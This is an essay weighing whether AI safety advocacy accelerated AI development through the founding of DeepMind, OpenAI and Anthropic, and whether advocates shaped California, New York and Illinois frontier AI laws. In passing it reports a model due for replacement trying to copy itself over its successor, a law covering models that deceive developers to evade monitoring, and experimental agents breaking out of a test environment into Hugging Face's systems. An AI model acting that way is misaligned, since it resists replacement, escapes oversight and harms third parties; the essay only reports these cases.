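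Jobs outside research also go unfilled. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an announcement for an online event, says that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while vacancies for programme managers, chiefs of staff and people who can run an organisation often attract only a few. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that such openings may still draw hundreds of applications, nearly all from people the employer considers unsuitable. Most fellowships select for research skills, so someone who would make a good operations manager has few ways to learn the field.

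Some jobs are open to people early in their careers. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found that most AI jobs on its board were for people with one to nine years' experience, and that these roles had grown the most. Fewer advertisements were for complete beginners or senior people, though employers often said privately that they wanted people with decades of experience.

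Most of this evidence comes from organisations that recruit, train or fund people, and they have an interest in finding that the field needs more people. The review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that it relies heavily on MATS and Coefficient Giving. But these organisations also report that promising juniors struggle to find places, which is easier to believe because it is awkward for them to admit.

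The multiplier therefore depends heavily on who is recruited. An able graduate who wins one of a few junior posts adds only the difference between her work and the runner-up's, at least while no one has time to supervise both. A senior researcher who can supervise four people adds his own work and makes room for four waiting candidates. Student groups, the most common influence in the survey, mainly produce graduates. Some of them will become the senior researchers the field lacks, but Hobbhahn took about eight years to get from reading *Superintelligence* to founding Apollo.

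A quicker option is to recruit people who are already senior in other fields. Anthropic (2026) has opened a residency for professors, company founders and experienced engineers who want to move into safety work. It lasts between six weeks and six months, pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and requires no background in machine learning. The company hopes each resident will then be able to continue in "AI research full-time, whether at Anthropic or elsewhere", which would also include capabilities research.

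## The case that advocacy feeds capabilities research

The strongest case that advocacy speeds up AI rests on founders like Shane Legg, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Each helped found one of the three leading AI companies and said publicly, before founding it or within about a year afterward, that AI might wipe out humanity. Founders are few, reporters have followed them closely, and some have discussed their motives, so claims about them are easier to check than claims about thousands of students.

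Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, takes the case furthest. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres argues that there would probably be no race to build AGI today without the people who fear AI. Torres is openly hostile to those people and relies mostly on other writers' reporting. Much of the history is still accurate, but it supports a weaker conclusion.

### How a warning becomes a company

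Some people who hear that AI could end the world decide to build it themselves. According to Torres, many do so because they think somebody will build it anyway, so it had better be them.

Investors and governments also learn from warnings how valuable advanced AI could be. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team at OpenAI and was very active in safety advocacy there, according to Ngo, who overlapped with him. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to extend its lead in AI, and he now runs an investment firm of the same name. Ngo reports that the firm recently put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production. The firm's research director, Carl Shulman, used to work at MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, when it was already trying to make advanced AI safe.

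Some commenters on Ngo's essay objected to this example. One doesn't consider the people at the firm part of AI safety at all. Another said that a man who openly calls for a race can't be accused of causing one by accident. That is a fair defence of Aschenbrenner against the charge of self-deception, but it does little to defend the movement, because safety advocates had spent years arguing that AI would be enormously powerful and he took a version of that argument to people with money.

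Finally, people who fear AI tend to fear it most in the hands of somebody they distrust, and starting a rival company can look like the obvious defence. Legg described a similar danger in 2011, when he told an interviewer that researchers were paying too little attention to the risks, but that more attention could also do harm, because an arms race might follow if large companies or governments secretly panicked.

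### DeepMind's first investor

Legg had been part of Yudkowsky's circle for years by then. He contributed to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky set up in 2001. Ngo says Legg also gave talks about the danger of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In the 2011 interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance that humans would die out within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

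Legg also explained why he would build something he feared. Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before working out how to build it, he thought this was a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody could say much about the safety of a machine without knowing how it would work. At DeepMind, according to TIME, he talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what it might do, partly to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim told the magazine that these conversations made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job of chief operating officer.

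DeepMind got its first significant money through the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had started in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the company, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation. He lectured on how the brain replays experiences during sleep, but his real aim was to get a minute with Thiel.

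Hassabis used the minute to talk about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. According to Business Insider's retelling of a New York Times account, he said that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, though both are worth the same. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million (Salon gives $1.85 million). A Substack *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's account of Hassabis and DeepMind, gives Yudkowsky a more direct role, saying that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Thiel.

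DeepMind's funding is firmly linked to Yudkowsky's circle, but it is much less clear that anyone's fear of AI produced the money. Hassabis went to the Summit to find an investor, and he won that investor over with chess. The circle also wasn't purely a safety movement then. SL4's description listed "strategies to accelerate the Singularity" among its topics, and the Summit was a celebration of AGI's promise as well as a discussion of its dangers. A gathering of rich AGI enthusiasts might have served Hassabis just as well without any of the warnings.

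Thiel's later behaviour also suggests that DeepMind could have raised money elsewhere before long. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's account, on the forum LessWrong, says that Thiel liked the investment in 2010 partly because it was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he wouldn't put in more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. If so, other investors were ready about two years later. Perhaps that was only because DeepMind already existed and had something to show them, in which case Thiel's early investment mattered more. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whom Torres presents as a crucial early backer, has said that he joined only the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

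### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the year Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that summer and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, praised it on his blog in early 2015, in a post where he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

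In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The two men and several others launched OpenAI that December. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

OpenAI's founding is a clear example of fear producing a rival. Its founders feared Google, which owned DeepMind, and DeepMind had found its first investor through Yudkowsky's conference. People worried about AI had thus helped to start DeepMind, whose success then frightened others with the same worry into starting OpenAI.

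In a 2023 tweet that Salon quotes, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman was in a position to know, but he was also needling Yudkowsky, who had been complaining about the race to build AGI, and Torres concedes that the tweet was partly trolling. The New York Times similarly reported that Yudkowsky and his writings had played key roles in the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI.

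It is harder to say how much Altman's own fear contributed. Torres quotes him saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world". He added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Ngo remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that quick progress would prevent a more sudden jump later, when computing power was plentiful. Ngo then learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have made computing power much less scarce, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives.

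If Ngo is right, Altman might have started an AI company even if he had never heard of Bostrom. That would weaken one link between advocacy and OpenAI but leave others. Musk's alarm about AI looks more consistent than Altman's, and OpenAI needed Musk's money and name. It also needed researchers, some of whom joined because they thought it would be the careful company. Warnings about AI could help OpenAI recruit them even if Altman didn't believe those warnings himself.

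In early 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Four months later he announced that he had founded another AI company, xAI.

### Anthropic and the fear of OpenAI

Anthropic has the strongest link of the three. Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 after a dispute with OpenAI's leaders, and said they wanted to put safety first. Amodei had worried about AI safety for years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity, and that people should take the possibility seriously even if it was unlikely.

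Anthropic's early money came from the same circles. Tallinn put in $25 million and led its first round of $124 million. Salon traces his concern about AI to Yudkowsky's blog posts, and cites a New York Times report that many of Anthropic's early employees were effective altruists. It is very hard to imagine Anthropic without the safety movement, whereas Legg might have become an AGI researcher without it, and Altman might have found another reason to take on Google.

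The founding of Anthropic may still have sped up AI less than this suggests, because its founders were already building the most advanced language models in the world. According to Ngo, Amodei had led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. If he and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI, it would have had their labour. Their leaving created a second company with its own investors (Amazon alone had put in $4 billion by 2024) and gave OpenAI a new competitor. That probably sped up AI overall, but by less than Anthropic's total output would suggest.

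Ngo complains instead that Amodei's racing on behalf of OpenAI did much to create the problem he now says he is solving by racing on behalf of Anthropic. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of speeding up the competition, and Ngo gives the company some credit for this. The restraint may not have achieved much. The LessWrong *Book review* says that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour about Anthropic. If that is true, Anthropic's existence was enough to hurry OpenAI, even with the chatbot held back.

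### Ngo's charge against the movement

Ngo saw some of this while working at DeepMind and then OpenAI, and *What just happened?* is partly a confession. He thinks alignment researchers pushed AI forward while they believed, or at least said, that they were making it safer. He calls the habit of producing the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization".

Ngo explains it partly by how these people reasoned. They judged each project by its likely effect on the whole future, which could go so many ways that a clever person could nearly always find a scenario in which the project he already wanted to do would help. The community might have caught the bad arguments, but its members were very reluctant to criticise powerful people or accuse one another of rationalising. Ngo includes himself in this criticism. He once voted strongly against a post that questioned the community's silence about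 AI companies, and he now thinks he did it because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He says prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he went to work there.

One of Ngo's examples shows how the race spread from one company to another. DeepMind's most senior scientists had strong views about which kinds of algorithm would lead to AGI, and they didn't expect language models to do so. Hassabis thought language was of limited value to a machine with no experience of the physical world. Then Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved to DeepMind from OpenAI. He argued that humans had already put their experience of the world into words, so text might be enough, and he knew that OpenAI had models more than ten times larger than any it had released. Mallaby, whom Ngo quotes, says that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". In 2020 Irving and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on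 Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. DeepMind would surely have noticed language models eventually, but a safety researcher made that happen sooner.

In the discussion under his essay, Ngo offers an analogy in which some people in 1905 foresee a terrible war and talk so vividly about modern weapons that several great powers set up departments to develop them. Some leading members of this group then take jobs in those departments, where they make weapons more accurate in order to spare civilians. Their success attracts hundreds of billions in new investment, and from then on, people who care about preventing war see weapons work as the normal career. Ngo argues that such a movement can no longer act together, because nobody can tell the members who are trying to prevent the war from those who have talked themselves into helping with it.

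Ngo firmly concludes that people who keep getting the opposite of what they say they want shouldn't be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. He leaves open whether speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't think he can reliably predict such large and distant effects.

In a long reply, Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise AI systems, agreed that alignment work had often made AI more commercially valuable and so drawn in investment. He also said that he followed much the same policy as the people Ngo criticised, and ought to change it if theirs had made things worse. But Ngo seemed to assume that their work had done almost no good, and Marks didn't think that was obvious. Another commenter objected more bluntly that the amount of harm has to matter if the charge is that the movement did enough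 to discredit itself.

Ngo answered that this would mean judging the sort of hypothetical history that he thinks nobody can judge reliably. That is consistent, but it means his essay can't establish whether the world is worse off, as he acknowledges. He does give good evidence that safety-minded people sped up AI, and Marks, who has strong reasons to resist the point, largely grants it.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

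Some critics of the AI industry, such as the linguist Emily Bender, think the warnings are themselves hype. A company that calls its product a possible threat to civilisation is also calling it the most powerful product ever made. Investors may mainly notice the claim about power, and politicians who are busy with future catastrophes have less time for the harm AI does now. Torres adds that the same people then present themselves as the ones to fix the problem, like a man who drills a hole in a boat and then says everyone will drown unless they make him captain. Tallinn, for example, joined a United Nations advisory body on AI.

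Whether the warnings are sincere and whether they promote the industry are separate questions. The critics have a weak case on sincerity, at least for the early years. Legg gave his warnings when he had no product to sell. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, commenting on *What just happened?*, recalls that in the years after 2018 the company told researchers to play down existential risk. If anyone asked about it, they were to say that such alarmism came from science fiction and wasn't useful, and then steer the conversation towards health or climate. It took months of lobbying inside the company to change this. The policy suggests that talk of doom was not good for business, since a communications department should have been among the first to notice if it were. However, this is one person's memory of one company, and the commenter blames middle managers more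 than the leadership.

Even sincere warnings can promote an industry. Torres's argument is much stronger here, because Yudkowsky's writing, his conference and LessWrong made AGI a respectable topic among people who could build or fund it. Such publicity matters most when few people take an idea seriously. In 2010 a persuasive blogger could make a real difference to whether an investor had heard of AGI. An investor in 2026 has used chatbots for years and can read the companies' revenue figures. Voters have heard the warnings too, and they mostly dislike AI. The hype argument therefore explains the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI better than it explains anything happening now.

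### Would somebody else have built it?

Much of the progress in AI happened without help from safety advocates. Neural networks had begun to beat other methods at recognising images by 2012. Chips kept getting cheaper. Google and Facebook set up large AI laboratories for commercial and scientific reasons, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ngo describes even OpenAI's first GPT model as mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, and neither came to AI through the safety movement.

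One commenter on Ngo's essay asked readers to imagine that everyone worried about extinction had refused to work on capabilities 15 years ago. The commenter thought that researchers at Google, Facebook and Nvidia, along with thousands of academics, would have carried on, but that progress would have been slower and less focused. Another commenter estimated that the safety community had brought AI forward by at most 24 to 48 months, because other organisations were already scaling up their models.

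The journalist Karen Hao thinks the companies mattered far more. In her book *Empire of AI*, she calls what OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable" and says it could only have come from there. Her reporting gives some support for this. Before GPT-3, researchers considered a model large if it took a few dozen chips to train, and many of Amodei's colleagues found his plan to use 10,000 absurd. At Google, the head of research, Jeff Dean, urged his division to pool its chips for one giant model, but its leaders didn't act until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for something so expensive without saying exactly what it would be good for.

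Ngo, who might be expected to welcome Hao's argument, thinks she goes too far because she doesn't take the falling price of computing seriously enough. He seems to be right. Suppose a training run costs $10 million and the price of computing halves every two years. The same run would cost $2.5 million after four years and about $600,000 after eight. Only someone with unusual faith in the project would pay $10 million, but a curious team inside a large company could spend $600,000 without asking the chief executive. Hao's evidence that others were slow to copy OpenAI suggests that without it they would have got there some years later, not that they would never have got there.

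A delay of two to four years would be large. Four years is roughly the time from the release of ChatGPT to the end of 2026.

The usual excuse for any one of the companies is that its rivals would have done the same soon afterwards. Ngo points out that the most likely rivals were also full of people who said they were motivated by safety and who made the same excuse. Adding up the companies' individual effects can therefore understate their combined effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would have been set back by three months if any one of the three companies had not existed, because the other two would have filled the gap. Those effects add up to nine months. But if none of the three had existed, the next serious builder might have been three years behind. The movement as a whole could then have brought AI forward by three years, even though each founder could truthfully say that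 his own company brought it forward by only three months.

That calculation overstates the effect of advocacy because it removes the companies, whereas removing the warnings would have left the founders in place. Hassabis would still have been a scientist with ambitious ideas about intelligence, and Altman would still have been in the business of starting companies. Some version of DeepMind seems likely without Yudkowsky, perhaps a few years later and with different investors. OpenAI is less certain, since it was founded out of concern about the dangers of AI, and Anthropic would almost certainly not exist. The warnings can therefore be blamed for less than the three years in the example.

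The founding stories also leave out everyone the warnings discouraged. A person who reads *Superintelligence* and decides not to start an AI company leaves no story for a journalist to report. Jan Kulveit, who works with an alignment research group in Prague, gave an example in his reply to Ngo. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them a scratchpad to think on. They recognised these as easy ways to advance capabilities, so they wrote nothing up and went back to theory. He says the group got roughly no credit for this and later had trouble keeping people and raising money.

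Cases like this probably don't come close to offsetting the founding of three companies. Other people soon published similar ideas, and one commenter who had argued for keeping another such technique quiet now doubts that it made any difference. But a history that includes only the founding of companies will overstate how often a warning leads someone to build AI.

### Credit for the concern as well as the companies

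A commenter on Bergal's post about capacity-building suggested that all three companies were founded, loosely speaking, as a result of recruiting people to work on existential risk. The commenter wrote that if the companies are counted among its results, such recruitment has probably done much more harm than good so far.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts the harms that broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. The movement has a long public record of worrying about AI for unselfish reasons and trying to solve the problem, and it is now one of the few sources people turn to when they want to know what to do about AI. Habryka thought that this might outweigh the harm from the acceleration, but he wasn't sure, and he still called it "pretty plausible" that the net effect was strongly negative.

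Bergal was more confident. She thinks the world would be worse off overall without the movement, because it would face the same dangers with less understanding of them. She also doubts that AI would have arrived late enough in that world to give society much useful time to prepare. A commenter on Ngo's essay described how Washington might look in such a world. The heads of the AI companies would never have said their technology could kill everyone. Advocates who went to see a senator would seem like complete outsiders, and the companies would campaign against them without having to explain away their own past statements.

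Habryka's rule is fair, and it is a good answer to people who blame the movement for Anthropic but don't credit it for how many politicians have now heard of the problem. But the rule has no bearing on whether advocacy sped up AI development.

The answer also depends on what the movement is compared with. One commenter on Ngo's essay thought it very unlikely that alignment was in worse shape than if the movement had never existed, but plausible that the movement had done worse than it could have by warning people, doing research and refusing to build. A second commenter objected that "backfired" normally means doing worse than no effort at all. That seems the fairer test of the past, but the comparison with a movement that refused to build is more useful to someone deciding now whether to join an AI company or donate to a campaign.

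Such a movement might not have found an audience, though. Kulveit cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI on principle and whose warnings now get a lot of attention. Kulveit suggests that a wiser Kokotajlo might have refused to join OpenAI, and then hardly anyone would have noticed him.

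## Whether advocates caused the AI safety laws

Three American states have passed laws aimed at catastrophes that the most advanced AI might cause: California in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. California's governor had vetoed a much stricter bill in 2024. Advocacy groups formally sponsored both Californian bills, so they were clearly involved. It is harder to tell what the states would have done without them, because AI companies, governors and a public that dislikes AI also had some influence.

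### SB 1047, the bill that failed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the 2024 bill, SB 1047. Scott Alexander told the supporters' side of its history on Astral Codex Ten, partly from anonymous sources. An ex-girlfriend of Alexander's had once explained AI risk to a state senator and heard months later that he had taken it to heart. Wiener had also been going to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists argued about the technology, and The New York Times traced the idea for the bill to those salons.

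In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and find votes for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, lists three sponsors. One, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is the lobbying arm of a research and advocacy group run by Dan Hendrycks. Another, Encode Justice, was a youth organisation. The third, Economic Security California Action, is a progressive non-profit that mainly wanted a public computing cluster for academics. Alexander says somebody made a deal to put the cluster and the AI safety proposals into one bill.

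*The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile account in Pirate Wires, also credits the bill's content to Hendrycks and his group, saying they "drafted the bill in all but name" after Open Philanthropy had given the group nearly $10 million. But it quotes Nathan Calvin, then the group's lawyer, as saying the group set up its lobbying arm because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help. So Wiener was already interested when he went looking for experts, though he may have got that interest from other people in the same circles.

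SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to prepare safeguards before training, including a way to shut the whole system down. They would have needed outside auditors and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence.

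Wiener softened the bill in August 2024, before the final votes. Calvin lists the concessions in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance". The state would not create a new regulatory division, and it could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. Wiener also dropped the threat of perjury charges.

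Anthropic came to support the bill after these changes, and Elon Musk's xAI supported it too, but OpenAI, Google and Meta stayed opposed. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned hardest in public. Y Combinator had promoted the idea that developers might go to jail just for failing to foresee misuse of their software, but Brookings explained that perjury requires knowingly stating something false. Opponents also made better arguments, telling Fortune (2024) that the wording was vague and that developers might be held responsible for what customers did with a modified model. One of the bill's sponsors told the magazine that he hadn't expected such a massive campaign against it.

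The legislature passed SB 1047 by 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might turn out just as dangerous. Alexander, who supported the bill, doubts that anyone really holds this view and suspects that rich donors influenced Newsom, but he is guessing. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had urged the veto.

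There is very strong evidence from advocates' allies, their opponents and the official record that advocates shaped SB 1047. They got a demanding bill through both houses of the California legislature, but opponents with better access to Governor Gavin Newsom persuaded him to veto it.

### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticized SB 1047, helped lead the group. Its report came out in June 2025, and within weeks Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to fit it. The youth group, now called Encode AI, also sponsored SB 53, along with Economic Security California Action and a newer safety group, the Secure AI Project (Encode AI, 2025).

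SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and take in over $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a safety report with each new model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

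The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators two days before the session ended, lists the concessions Wiener made to the bill's opponents. He dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030. He cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of models they used only internally, and contractors lost whistleblower protection.

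Still, the same analysis is the best single piece of evidence that advocates influenced a law that passed, because it shows legislators using the advocates' arguments. The committee's staff quoted Hendrycks's textbook. They cited *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, and the statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They also described an experiment by Hobbhahn's Apollo Research in which a model due for replacement tried to copy itself over its successor.

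The law's definitions also reflect the advocates' particular worries. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model that escapes its developer's control, and a company must report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring. A legislature responding to voters' anger about jobs or electricity bills would be unlikely to have thought of these dangers.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, disputes how much the advocates mattered. He told Politico that in states like California the question was never whether regulation would happen, but "what kind." He has an interest in saying so, because it makes OpenAI's lobbying look like cooperation with the inevitable. He is probably right that California would have regulated AI in some way, since Newsom signed several other AI bills in the same season that he vetoed SB 1047. But those bills dealt with things like deepfakes,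 and Lehane's account leaves open whether California would have passed a law about catastrophes without the advocates.

Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, gives another reason to credit the advocates: SB 53 grew out of SB 1047's failure. Newsom convened his experts because he had vetoed the first bill, so without that bill SB 53 would at least have needed some other starting point. Tran also mentions a cause that advocates didn't arrange. In May 2024 it came out that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and the scandal built support for protecting whistleblowers.

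There is strong evidence that advocates changed what SB 53 covers, and fairly good evidence that California would have had no law of this type by 2026 without them. It is less clear how much they changed companies' behaviour. OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against the bill. Anthropic, the only major developer to back it openly, said in its letter of support that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and several rivals already followed.

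### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. As passed, the bill would have barred companies from releasing unsafe models, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then offered to sign it if she could replace the whole text with a near copy of SB 53.

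City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the bargaining. The sponsors got back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which also applies when a company has reason to believe one has occurred. They also got a new office to oversee AI and a requirement for more detailed safety plans. They lost the ban on unsafe releases and a threshold based on computing cost, which would have covered foreign and start-up developers with little revenue. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the law takes effect in January 2027 and applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

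Most of the final text therefore came from California, and whatever influence advocates had on SB 53 carried over to New York. The evidence for any further influence is weaker. Calvin, who now works for Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had weakened the law by pressing Hochul to follow California's model. His account shows who was fighting over the bill, but not how much outside groups contributed compared with Bores, who studied the subject himself and bargained hard.

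Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it also applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, each covered company must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, which neither California nor New York requires.

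| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York | Illinois |
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | In force January 2026 | In force January 2027 | In force January 2027 |
| Bars release of unsafe models | Yes | No | Removed | No |
| Independent audits | Yes | Removed | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

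Advocates can more plausibly claim credit for the audits in SB 315 than for any other part of it. They asked for audits in 2024 and lost them in 2025. At a hearing in May 2026, an industry lobbyist objected that no company in America was accredited to audit such models, and Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project answered that there were ways to do it, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026).

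But OpenAI and Anthropic also negotiated over the bill, and both endorsed it. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, reports that the Senate sponsor dropped a version with extra protections for children after the talks revealed various parties' "red lines". Companies wanted states to copy one another's laws so that the companies would face something like a single national standard. With both companies in favour, the House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

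In April, OpenAI backed a different Illinois bill, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. A law professor who works on AI liability told Fortune (2026) that this approach was "pretty indefensible". By mid-May, OpenAI had endorsed a bill with mandatory audits. Calvin had expected the company to fight for a version without the audits, and guessed that it had realised its earlier tactics weren't working.

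We have decent evidence that years of pressure from advocates led Illinois lawmakers to consider audits, but less evidence that this pressure explains why the law passed. The answer also depends on whether Anthropic counts as an advocate. It said it was the first AI company to support SB 315. If its lobbying counts as a delayed effect of the safety movement it came from, advocacy did more for these laws than the work of Encode and its allies suggests. But by the same reasoning, Anthropic's models are also an effect of the movement, and they count toward the case that advocacy sped up AI development.

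### Incidents, new models and data centres

Something other than advocacy may have persuaded the legislators, but the incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 can't explain the state laws, because Pritzker had signed the last of them two weeks earlier. A large group of OpenAI's experimental agents had broken out of their testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident frightened a lot of people, including some at OpenAI.

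More capable models are a more plausible cause. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject before Wiener wrote any AI safety bill. Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 315, told Moore that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months and that legislators felt the need to move as fast as possible. By spring 2026, some models could also help carry out destructive cyberattacks, which probably made Illinois legislators more willing to act. Those models can't have influenced SB 1047, the strictest of the four bills, because it came two years earlier.

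Anger about data centres has been stronger than any of this. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the day of the November 2026 midterm elections. But that anger leads people to limit construction, not to draft a reporting system for deceptive models. It probably affected the safety laws mainly by making it politically risky for politicians to be seen siding with AI companies.

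These causes also worked together. A public that distrusts AI gives legislators a reason to pass something, and a group with a finished draft strongly influences what they pass. If so, removing either cause might have prevented the law, and dividing the credit into shares that add up to 100% makes no sense.

### Do the warnings change people's minds?

Most voters favour regulation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, who chose between pairs of policies on June 10 and 11, 2026. When the choice was "an outright ban vs. no regulation", 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. In another pairing, only 21% chose a ban on more powerful AI and 66% chose the alternative, so voters seem to want strict rules much more than they want AI stopped. A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems had 86% support. Overriding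 state AI laws was the least popular proposal tested, at 16%. The Institute campaigns for AI regulation and chose the pairs, and people offered only a ban or no regulation may choose the ban without liking it much.

The survey can't show where these opinions came from. But in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. If advocates had created these opinions, one would expect the public to worry most about the things advocates talk about, such as existential risk.

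Experiments on messages had similar results. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and that those about existential risk did worst, again in every group.

People who sit through a whole talk on AI risk do seem to become more worried about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event that combined a lecture with a conversation. The median estimate of the existential risk from developing advanced AI unimpeded was already 50% beforehand and rose to 70% afterwards. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates the most. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI and human extinction. The survey also had no comparison group and didn't test whether the change lasted.

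Focus groups from August 2026 suggest that a more ordinary audience needs to hear about a case of real harm before it considers an AI catastrophe plausible. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) was designed to lead people from their present worries about AI to catastrophe and then regulation, but participants didn't find catastrophe plausible until they heard about the Hugging Face incident. They also started talking about *The Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood.

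Polls and focus groups don't measure whether advocacy changes what legislators do. A few well-timed conversations with Scott Wiener may have mattered more than anything the public heard.

### The industry's resistance

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily against these laws. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a second aim: to punish legislators who push for state rules.

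When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was 42% of everything the two sides spent on congressional primaries that year. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

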